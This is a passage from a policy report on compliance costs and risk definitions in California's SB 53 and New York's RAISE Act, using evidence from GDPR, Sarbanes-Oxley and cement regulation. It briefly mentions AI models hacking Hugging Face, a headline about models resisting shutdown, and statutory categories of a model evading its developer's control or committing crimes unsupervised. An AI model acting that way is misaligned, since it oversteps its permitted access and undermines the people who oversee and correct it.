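The two states' deadlines for reporting incidents differ, which affects small developers as well as large ones. The simplest solution is to meet New York's 72-hour deadline in both states. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make sure their procedures let them distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to report it. A large company can keep people on call for this, but in a small one the engineers who make that judgment may also be trying to fix the problem.

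New York also charges large frontier developers for its new oversight office, and this fee could be about as large as the cost of the paperwork. If the office cost $4 million a year and five companies shared the bill equally, each would pay $800,000. That is 0.16 percent of revenue for the company just over the threshold and 0.004 percent for the $20 billion company. If the department instead split the bill in proportion to revenue, the largest companies would pay nearly all of it. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the actual fees will be known once the first bills go out.

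## What happened to small firms under comparable rules in other industries?

Economists have studied what happened to smaller firms after new rules on personal data, air pollution and company accounts, and how firms act when they are close to the size at which they lose an exemption. These studies show how companies behave once a law is in force, which forecasts of what AI laws will cost can't do.

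### Rules that applied to firms of every size

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how organisations collect, share and use personal data. It took effect on May 25, 2018, and regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking it. Most of its duties apply to companies of any size.

For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg visited more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018 from what looked like a French address. They recorded which companies supplied each site with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and links to social media. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used 15 percent fewer suppliers. Sites were more likely to keep their largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook accounted for much of that increase.

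Small suppliers lost this business through their customers' decisions, whether or not they could afford to comply. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer a large supplier because it offers a better product or a smaller legal risk. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), companies that deal directly with consumers also have an advantage over third-party advertising firms. The increase in concentration did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that site owners' choices caused it, rather than any greater willingness among visitors to consent to a name they know.

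By the end of 2018, the number of links and the concentration had both returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where there were still 6 percent fewer links and concentration was 6.3 percent higher. Websites had been adding suppliers for over a decade, so the number of links might have grown without the regulation. The recovery may also have happened because sites stopped worrying about enforcement, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until late 2020. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the regulation, takes the 17 percent rise in concentration as a sign that small and medium-sized firms are increasingly disadvantaged, but the rise is weak evidence for this because it largely disappeared within eight months.

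*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports much larger effects on mobile apps, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47 percent. The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3 percent of use. The drop in new apps mattered more, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. Launches of apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as launches overall.

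The same researchers surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. Part of the damage was lost revenue, which 38 percent of those who relied on advertising reported.

Kollnig and Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps, then carried out its first large removal of outdated apps in ten years. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop in its store.

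This objection makes the figure for disappearing apps an unreliable measure of the law's effect. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches in Apple's store also dropped by about half. But they had no comparison group of developers clearly unaffected by the GDPR. In the year after it took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 percent in six countries outside the EU. Either the GDPR affected developers everywhere or something else was happening at the same time. The study also counts apps rather than companies, so it can't show whether large developers gained at the expense of small ones.

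The cement industry is a closer match for frontier AI because it has few producers and its plants are very expensive. After the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, existing cement plants had to obtain operating permits, and anyone building a new plant also had to pay engineers to certify its effects on air and water. Industry sources expected certification to cost $5 million to $10 million. A large plant cost about $350 million, so certification seemed to add at most 3 percent to the cost of entry.

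Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, reached a very different answer by inferring the cost of entry from companies' behavior. If few companies build plants where a new plant looks profitable, entry must be expensive. He used about two decades of data on American cement plants to estimate the average sunk cost of entry, which is money a company can't recover if it later leaves. Excluding the cost of building capacity, this rose 22 percent, from $183 million before the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments to $223 million afterwards. His data contain 15 entries before the amendments and four after.

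Ryan then simulated a typical regional market with two established producers and room for two more. With the higher entry cost, the market had four producers 40 percent less often, and the average price of cement rose from $66.82 to $68.36. The largest producer's profits rose by $33 million, or 6 percent, although that estimate has a wide margin of error. Its own permit cost $5 million to $10 million. Hviid and Olczak described this situation, in which an incumbent gains from a rule that it also has to pay for. Ryan put the total loss to the national market at at least $810 million, without counting the benefits of cleaner air.

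His estimate of the amendments' effect includes the effect of anything else that made new plants less attractive in the 1990s. The estimated rise in entry costs, about $41 million, is four times the industry's highest figure for certification. Delay and uncertainty about approval could explain some of that gap, but so could changes unrelated to the amendments.

### What an exemption saves

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, and requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed both requirements for companies in which outsiders held less than $75 million of shares. These companies later had to assess their own controls,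 but in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the outside audit.

Large companies pay more for audits in total, but small ones pay much more relative to their size. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces 2006 figures from the Government Accountability Office. The smallest companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, and the largest paid 13 cents, as Fox News reported at the time.

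| Market value of the company | Median audit fees per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|
| $75 million or less | $1.14 |
| $75 million to $250 million | $0.56 |
| $250 million to $500 million | $0.40 |
| $500 million to $700 million | $0.30 |
| $700 million to $1 billion | $0.25 |
| Over $1 billion | $0.13 |

These are total audit bills, so they include work companies would have paid for without the act. To isolate the act's effect, researchers compare companies just above the $75 million line with those just below it, which should be similar in most other ways. Iliev used this approach in *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010) and found that compliance reduced the market value of small firms. An early version of his study reported that their audit fees doubled in the first year.

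Regulators expected the cost to fall as companies gained experience. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019) tested this on companies with a public float between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Companies required to have the outside audit paid 50 percent more in audit fees than exempt companies and had 25 percent higher general overheads. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then returned to about its early size once regulators began to look more closely at how auditors tested controls. The researchers found no evidence that the audits made company accounts more reliable.

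More recent figures are lower. The Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) tracked 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change. Some companies had started paying for the extra work a year earlier, so this figure understates the increase. The agency warns that the sample does not represent all listed companies.

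The agency also heard that complying with a rule can become more expensive even when its text stays the same. A member of one company's audit committee said that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The auditing standard had not changed since 2007. The member blamed the demands of the board that inspects auditors, but the board's officials said their approach had been consistent. New York's AI office could similarly raise costs by demanding more of developers without any change to the law.

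Exempt companies therefore save a significant amount of money, and several told regulators that they would spend it on research. But they may also have to sell their shares for less. Some of the studies that the Government Accountability Office reviewed found this effect among newly listed companies with lighter disclosure duties, presumably because investors knew less about them. An exempt company can choose to have the audit anyway, and since 2020 its annual report has included a checkbox to show whether it did.

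Two later exemptions resemble California's treatment of AI laboratories with little revenue. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted companies with revenue below $100 million from the outside audit, even if their public float was as high as $700 million. It had in mind businesses such as biotechnology firms, which may spend years developing a product before they sell anything. In 2012 Congress had already exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, partly to help them raise money from the public. An exemption can lower the costs of the firms it covers without bringing in many new ones, and the Government Accountability Office says the effect of the 2012 exemption on the number of companies going public is unclear.

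### Do firms stop growing at the line?

An exemption that ends at a fixed size gives companies a reason to stay below it. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008) looked for this behavior in the period after the first postponement of Section 404. They compared companies below the $75 million threshold with slightly larger ones that had to comply, and checked how the difference between the two groups had changed since the 1999–2001 period, before the act existed.

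Exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below the threshold a year later. Those closest to it, with a public float of at least $45 million, cut investment by 3.3 percent of their total assets compared with smaller exempt companies. They were also more likely to pay cash to shareholders, which lowers a company's value. Some tactics only made companies look worse. Exempt companies tended to release more bad news and report lower earnings in the second quarter, at the end of which the regulator took its annual measurement of public float.

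Gao, Wu and Zimmerman could not tell whether managers were protecting shareholders from a wasteful expense or protecting themselves from scrutiny. The rules also gave companies an unusually strong reason to stay below the $75 million threshold. Before December 2005, a company that had crossed it kept the heavier duties until both its revenue and its public float had been below $25 million for two years in a row.

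A later study, *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, used about 161,000 annual reports from 1993 to 2015 to measure how far companies held themselves back. Before the act, the number of companies just under $75 million was about what the overall pattern predicted. Afterwards, there were more than predicted, both immediately below the threshold and at around $70 million. A 2016 summary of the research, *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), suggests that some companies left a margin in case their share price jumped on the day of measurement.

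The size of the cluster implies that companies near the line reduced their public float by about $1.7 million, or roughly 2 percent. For them to think this worthwhile, compliance must have cost them about $4 million to $6 million over the long run. Most of the companies that responded to the line therefore trimmed their float slightly rather than abandoning plans to grow.

Some of them kept investing and changed only how they raised the money. Public float counts common shares, so a company can borrow or lease equipment without moving closer to the $75 million threshold. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) makes this argument and reports that exempt companies became 4.3 percentage points more likely to raise money through preferred stock, which does not count towards the float. Only 4.4 percent of the companies in the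 sample used preferred stock at all. For these exempt companies, the threshold distorted their finances more than their growth. This is hard to reconcile with the cut in investment that Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found, though the two findings may be true of different companies.

French labour law is a harsher example. A firm that reaches 50 employees takes on many duties, including setting up a works council and following more demanding procedures for large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more of them just below 50 employees than just above. They fitted an economic model to the pattern and estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Their main estimate of the loss to the country was 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent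 if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

These totals depend heavily on the model, and some firms may have under-reported their staff instead of limiting hiring. The study is still useful for the entrenchment argument because it estimates who gained and who lost. Workers lost most and large firms lost somewhat, while small firms gained most because they avoided the duties and could hire at lower wages. A company seeking protection from small rivals would want the opposite. But France also lost output because productive firms stayed smaller than they would have been, and those that stopped at 49 employees did not grow enough to challenge large firms.

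Whether a rule imposes a per-worker cost or a fixed one matters as much as the size of the cost. The French rules add to the cost of every worker once a firm crosses the threshold, so the burden continues as the firm grows. A fixed cost matters less as a firm grows past the threshold, so a firm that expects to become much larger has little reason to delay crossing it.

### The burden on firms in the middle

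Exemptions spare the smallest firms, and the largest can spread a fixed cost over a great deal of revenue, but mid-sized firms have neither advantage. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic looked for this pattern across the American economy in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They estimated how much of the wage bill went on complying with government rules, using records of jobs at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014 and descriptions of the tasks in each job.

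The average share was 1.34 percent, and the share rose with size up to about 500 employees, then fell. If compliance were only a fixed cost for everyone, the share would be highest in the smallest workplaces and fall steadily with size, as audit fees do in the table above. One would expect a peak in the middle if many rules exempt small firms or if inspectors seldom visit them.

The estimate covers all regulations together, so it can't show that any one exemption shifted the burden. It also relies on job titles to identify what people do, and it leaves out equipment and outside lawyers, which small firms may rely on more. Even so, it is a better guide than a single law to what happens when a country repeatedly exempts small firms. The smallest firms pay less, and the highest rate falls on firms that have outgrown their exemptions but can't yet easily afford the duties.

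For competition, this matters more than the average cost. Mid-sized firms are often best placed to take customers from the leaders, so an exemption can help many small firms without helping the few that the largest companies worry about.

### When the exceptions cancel the exemption

The GDPR requires organisations to keep written records of how they handle personal data. Article 30 exempts those with fewer than 250 employees, a group that includes nearly every business in Europe, unless their handling of data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive information such as health data.

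Europe's data protection authorities confirmed in 2018 that any one of these conditions is enough to remove the record-keeping exemption. They gave the example of a small organisation that regularly handles data about its own staff, which has to keep records of that activity because it is not occasional. Any firm with a payroll is in the same position. It can leave out activities that are occasional and harmless, but it still has to know the rule, sort its activities and maintain a record. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees and removing the exemption only where the risk to people is high, which suggests that it thought the original exemption gave too little relief.

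The Sarbanes-Oxley exemption works better than the one in Article 30 because a company can tell from one or two figures whether it qualifies. AI developers can check California's and New York's exemptions the same way. The EU Code's concessions to small firms are closer to Article 30, since they leave the expensive testing in place.

### How much of this carries over to frontier AI

The studies cover thousands of companies, most of them tiny compared with frontier AI developers. A typical app developer may have earned less from an app than legal advice about it would have cost, while training a model above 10^26 FLOP requires a far larger budget. The GDPR also restricted the product itself, by limiting the data that apps could use to sell advertising, whereas the California and New York laws mainly require developers to describe and disclose what they do. Even if the GDPR caused the entire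 fall in new apps, that fall is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effects of laws like SB 53.

California's revenue threshold is also unlikely to hold companies back as the $75 million threshold did. Suppose a developer with just over $500 million in revenue is worth $5 billion. At the top of Rinehart's range, the present value of its long-run paperwork costs would be about $7 million at a 10 percent discount rate, or 0.14 percent of the company's value. For a company at the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold, the equivalent cost was 5 to 8 percent of its public float. California also reassesses revenue each year, so a company whose revenue falls back below the threshold regains its exemption the following year.

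Companies have more reason to stay below the computing threshold, because even one with large revenue has no obligations under either state's law if it keeps its models just under 10^26 FLOP. It would give up very little capability, provided it was content to stay behind the leaders. Some companies borrowed instead of issuing shares, which suggests that firms generally look for the easiest way to change the number the regulator measures. In AI that could mean distilling another developer's model, or building on an open one, instead of doing a long training run. A cluster of models just under 10^26 FLOP would be evidence that developers are avoiding the threshold, but they haven't yet released enough models for a cluster to be visible.

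The pressure that mid-sized firms faced in other industries should also affect AI developers that have just passed $500 million in revenue, but less severely, because the paperwork costs them so little. If legislators added duties that required more staff, these developers would be affected first.

Pressure from customers could matter more than compliance costs, as it did for websites' suppliers under the GDPR. But the GDPR could make a website liable for what happened to its visitors' data, which gave it a reason to drop an unfamiliar supplier. SB 53 puts no such liability on AI companies' customers, so they seem less likely than websites were to switch to large suppliers.

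The cement study is harder to dismiss because certification, like AI paperwork, was a small part of the total investment. Certification cost 1.4 to 2.9 percent of the price of a large cement plant, and paperwork costs up to 1.1 percent of the price of a $100 million training run. If the Clean Air Act amendments caused most of the fall in entry that Ryan measured, then low paperwork costs relative to investment do not prove that a law is harmless to entrants.

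The American AI laws will probably have a weaker effect, for three reasons. A cement company had to get each new plant certified and could be delayed or refused, while an AI developer can publish its report on the day it releases a model. The extra certification also applied only to new plants, whereas California gives the lightest duties to developers that are only starting to earn money. Finally, demand for cement was fairly stable, so a newcomer had to win sales from established producers. Demand for AI has been growing fast enough that an entrant could pay a modest extra cost and still expect to profit.

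Those differences shrink if a law starts to require approval before release. They are also smaller in Europe, where a model's size triggers the duties, rather than its developer's revenue. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. Under the GDPR, the websites that dropped the most suppliers were those with only a small share of European visitors. They had the least to gain from Europe, but their fines could still be based on worldwide revenue. For similar reasons, a new AI developer with few European customers might keep its model out of Europe, leaving that market to companies already large enough to comply.

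## Do the laws fix the leading companies' idea of risk?

Besides objecting to compliance costs, critics say these laws write the leading companies' idea of risk into statute, and so make later developers and regulators think about danger in the same terms.

California's definition of catastrophic risk is the best test of the claim, because the main duties in SB 53 mostly do not cover dangers outside that definition.

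### California's definition

Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two levels of harm. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

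- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up gradually. Suppose an unsupervised model commits 10,000 unrelated frauds of $200,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the threshold. But a court might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, since the statute doesn't define "incident".

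The human oversight condition matters just as much. If a criminal gang directs a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the attack does not fit the second item on the list, however many people it kills. It would count only if the model had also escaped someone's control.

The statute then excludes three kinds of risk. A developer can disregard risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It can also disregard risk from lawful activity of the federal government, including lawful military use. The third exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

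### Where the law and the companies differ

The table compares this definition with the companies' current documents and with the systemic risks named in the EU Code of Practice. The Anthropic column combines the company's voluntary policy with its own list of what its compliance framework contains. The OpenAI column also covers both of OpenAI's documents. The next column uses Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models.

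| Risk | California SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | If the model gives expert-level help | Yes | Yes, with safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | If the model evades its developer or user | Yes, along with sabotage by AI | Yes | Yes, under misalignment | Yes |
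| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Yes | Not named | Yes, under loss of control | Not named | Not named |
| AI that accelerates or automates AI research | No | In its voluntary policy | Yes, as self-improvement | Yes | Not a category of its own |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Not named | Only in its compliance document | Yes, as exploratory | Yes |

Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in every column, which supports the critics. The details support them less.

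The companies' frameworks cover more kinds of cyberattack than California's statute does. OpenAI's middle tier describes a model that makes small organisations much more capable attackers, and Google's threshold also concerns the help a model gives to people. California's definition includes a cyberattack only when no human is meaningfully supervising it. A developer that followed only the statute could therefore leave out attacks by people using a model, which its competitors already test for.

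The statute also omits AI that speeds up the development of more powerful AI, a risk the companies take very seriously. Google has a threshold for a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost. It recommends stronger security for such a model than for one that helps with weapons or cyberattacks, because a thief could use the model to build more dangerous ones. The equivalent threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy involves AI compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under SB 53, such acceleration matters only if it could lead to one of the listed events. If legislators had simply copied the companies' lists, they would probably have included it.

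OpenAI seems to have taken the crimes in its definition of loss of control from California's SB 53. Its 2026 compliance document defines loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. SB 53 lists the same four crimes in the same order.

California's legislature also did not adopt OpenAI's idea of how bad a catastrophe has to be, and its lower threshold covers more. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's threshold for damage is less than a hundredth of that dollar amount. OpenAI acknowledges in its compliance document that the two policies may define catastrophic risk differently.

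OpenAI restates the California threshold as "greater than 50 fatalities", but the statute also counts serious injuries. An explosion that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would meet the statute's threshold but not OpenAI's version. OpenAI gives the figure as one example of severe harm, so it may still count such a case as severe, but its staff could easily come to remember the narrower version.

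The treatment of publicly available information could matter to entrants. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a baseline without generative AI. Under California's exclusion, a developer likewise cannot dismiss a danger by pointing out that a competitor's model already provides the same information. When deciding whether to release a model, however, Google may consider that other public models are just as capable and less well protected, so its own release would add little risk. That reasoning would help a company that was catching up, because the leaders would usually have released similar models first. The company could still use this reasoning to justify a release in California, where the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, but it would have to disclose the risk.

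### Manipulation

Companies can quickly change which risks they track, as their treatment of manipulation shows. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It dropped persuasion in April 2025. According to its announcement of the change, OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable".

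Persuasion fits the last of these criteria poorly. A campaign to mislead voters may take months, and other people can expose it before the election. Persuasion is also hard to measure before release, because its success depends on how real people respond. OpenAI still holds that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing beforehand. This is a reasonable way to manage the risk, but it also means that a company can remove a danger from its list because the danger does not suit the company's preferred tests.

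Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and developed new tests that involve human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google recommends only moderate security for models with this ability, reasoning that the harm would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself.

The European Commission had released the final Code two months earlier. It requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. OpenAI's compliance document has the same four categories, as does *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), a developer's policy hosted by METR. It seems likely that OpenAI restored the manipulation category because of the Code. If so, European rules changed a leading company's idea of risk instead of fixing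 it in place.

The restored category, manipulation, has little detail, though. OpenAI's public document has three tiers for each of the other risks but none for this one. Google and OpenAI both call their approach exploratory and warn in the same words that it "may be substantially changed over time". Google's version appeared a month before OpenAI's. The companies may have copied each other or a common source, and either would help make one cautious treatment of manipulation standard. Since the Code requires measurable tiers, the AI Office could press both companies for more detail.

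### Harms that none of the lists names

None of the lists has a category for mass unemployment, government surveillance or the concentration of economic power, though the companies know about these dangers. Anthropic warns that AI could give authoritarian governments new tools for repression and flood public life with misinformation. It adds that a few companies or countries "could lock in advantages that leave others behind", which is close to what critics of the safety laws fear.

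Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, covers none of these. It recommends focusing on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, which Anthropic chose as risks whose harm would be severe, difficult to reverse and plausible in the near term. Unemployment or entrenched power could also fit that description. A better reason for leaving them out is that a developer can test whether its model helps to make a pathogen, but testing a single model can't show what AI will do to the labour market.

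Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* objects to other omissions in SB 53, which it scores against ten principles for governing AI. The law gets zero for data stewardship, because it has no rules on where training data comes from or who owns it, and zero for explainability. It gets ratings of vague or partial on the other eight principles. The analysis also faults the law for ignoring automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

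The low scores partly reflect a difference in purpose, since the principles cover a model's whole life and SB 53 deals with catastrophe. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise contrasts the law's focus with concerns about misinformation and privacy. California has separate privacy rules, and SB 53's definition doesn't prevent the legislature from dealing with other harms in other laws. The omissions would do more damage if officials treated the definition as a complete account of AI's dangers.

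The European approach covers a wider range of harms. CSIS found that it includes infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm, none of which the American bills count on its own. Signatories to the Code must also look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. But companies have most reason to build tests for the risks they know they must assess, so the named risks are likely to get most of the attention.

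### From California to a draft federal bill

In July 2025, California's bill still set the casualty threshold in its definition at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September the threshold was 50, one of the few late changes that made the bill stricter. CSIS found that all the American bills it compared set thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths, together with $1 billion in damage, so California's figures were typical of what legislators were considering.

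New York adopted California's definitions when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, and OpenAI repeated the figures in its compliance document in May. In June, Anthropic recommended that Congress define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53.

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft kept California's numbers but left chemical,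 radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion, out of the grounds for blocking a model.

Critics said the thresholds were too high. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that they were "pulled directly from existing standards in California law". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and answers that the thresholds were always a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. He argues that political support for regulation has grown since then, and cites OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face as an example of what has changed.

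Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, because in California the number determines which risks a company has to describe, while in Anthropic's draft federal bill it would determine when the government could stop a release. Suppose evaluators expected a model to cause an attack that would kill 40 people. In California, the developer could leave that risk out of its report. Under the draft, the government could not use the new power to keep the model off the market. A legislature might sensibly accept a high threshold for reporting and still want a much lower one for blocking a release that could kill people.

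Cimino pointed out that the threshold would not remove a company's liability or the government's other powers. He also wrote that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Public criticism can therefore get a threshold reconsidered after it has spread from one text to another, at least while the new text is still a draft.

In an essay on AI policy, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53. A year after supporting the state law, the company cited it as an existing standard. This shows how a company can help to create a precedent and then rely on it, but it doesn't show that Anthropic chose the number 50.

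### How an idea of risk could become fixed

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The statute doesn't define whose agreement counts as a consensus, so the leading companies are well placed to form one. Anthropic opens the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with recommendations for the whole industry. Google describes its security levels as the minimum for every developer whose models reach its thresholds. Google's reading list on safety frameworks includes pages by Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the three companies founded with Microsoft.

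California requires a developer only to describe its approach, so a newcomer that disagreed with the consensus could say so in its framework. But it would have to defend that choice to customers and officials who had already read the leaders' documents. The pressure to conform is greater in Europe, where signatories have to keep up with the state of the art.

Legislatures copy from one another because it saves work and the text has already survived lobbying. A shared definition of risk keeps compliance cheap, but it is also harder to change, because a state that adopts a better one raises costs for every company that must comply.

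A definition of risk can influence how people think beyond what a law's text requires. If officials learn about AI risk from company frameworks, they may come to share the companies' outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. Evaluators could have a similar effect. Anthropic's federal proposal would require independent evaluators to assess its four listed risks, and suggests that the government could license the evaluators. Evaluation firms would then hire biologists and security specialists, and might have no one who could recognise another kind of danger. If tests improved only for the listed risks, a company that tracks only measurable risks, as OpenAI does, would have another reason to leave the others out.

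The definition also affects what evidence the state will collect. SB 53 requires developers to report certain events, including harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that injures someone. They do not have to report a wave of suicides linked to a chatbot, or a fraud that a human directed. If the legislature later asks which dangers have materialised, the official reports will mostly concern those it had in mind when it passed the law. Journalists, courts and researchers will have other evidence, but it will be less systematic.

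This is still mostly a prediction, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The clearest case so far is the spread of California's numbers.

### How much room the laws leave

Defenders can fairly reply that the American laws leave the most technical choices to each developer. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, SB 53's disclosure duties simply require a developer to explain "whether and how" it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A company can also revise its thresholds if it publishes a justification.

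The companies revise their voluntary policies so often that a law that had copied their thresholds in 2025 would already be out of date. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. The latest introduced a lower set of thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons because the old wording didn't match the threat closely enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists another update, to the company's threshold for automated AI research.

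This flexibility addresses only part of the critique. A developer can decide when a model becomes dangerous and what to do about it, but it cannot replace California's list of dangers with its own. It can voluntarily cover other dangers, as OpenAI did with manipulation. Only legislation can change the statute's list, and the annual review that SB 53 requires does not cover it.

Defenders also point out that the companies did not invent these categories alone. Google's sources for its framework include British government guidance and the work of METR, which first proposed such documents. SB 53's findings credit the expert group that Governor Newsom convened. *AISN 63 California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, describes the bill as an attempt to codify that group's recommendations for transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But these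 recommendations concern how to regulate, not which harms to count, so they are little evidence of where the definition came from. GovAI calls company frameworks a foundation for the Californian, New York and European laws.

The evidence suggests the laws have fixed a general idea of risk that the leading companies share with many researchers and officials. That idea focuses on sudden disasters that a developer can trace to a dangerous ability in one model. California and New York have also fixed the numbers and the list of events that count. They have not fixed the companies' thresholds, tests or safeguards, and California's definition of risk is broader than the companies' own on some points and narrower on others.

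It is harder to show that this shared idea gives incumbents an advantage. No developer with a sound but different approach to safety is known to have failed to satisfy SB 53, and the text would let such a company explain its method. New developers might be at a disadvantage in assessing nuclear weapons risks. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study the development of these weapons outside a classified setting, and that it consults national security officials about the risk. A new developer may not have those contacts, though it could comply in California by describing honestly how little it had been able to test.

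A narrow definition is therefore most likely to disadvantage people whose injuries it does not count, such as victims of many small frauds or of a manipulation campaign. SB 53 would give neither entrants nor incumbents credit for testing for those dangers.

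## Can the laws be corrected as evidence comes in?

Defenders of these laws argue that legislators don't have to get every number and definition right the first time, because officials can revise the rules as experience accumulates. This process is called regulatory learning. If it works, a threshold that starts to burden entrants, or a definition that misses a real danger, will soon be corrected.

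### The theory behind the reply

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government steps in. A technology standard dictates equipment or methods, and a performance standard dictates results. Management-based regulation requires a company to study its own risks and plan how to control them. Under food safety law, for example, a seafood processor identifies the points where contamination could enter, sets limits such as a maximum storage temperature, checks that they are met, and records what it does when the fish gets too warm.

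They argued that this approach suits industries where companies differ too much for a single method to work and where regulators can't easily measure the result that matters. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. Requiring a plan also lets an entrant find a cheaper method than the incumbents use. But a company's interests may not match the public's, so regulators must be able to tell a serious plan from one written only to satisfy the requirement.

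Sabel and Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in *Learning from Difference* (2008), adds a way to revise the general rule. They drew it from policymaking in the European Union and described a cycle:

1. central and local bodies agree on broad goals and provisional ways to measure progress;
2. local bodies, which may be companies or national regulators, pursue the goals in their own way;
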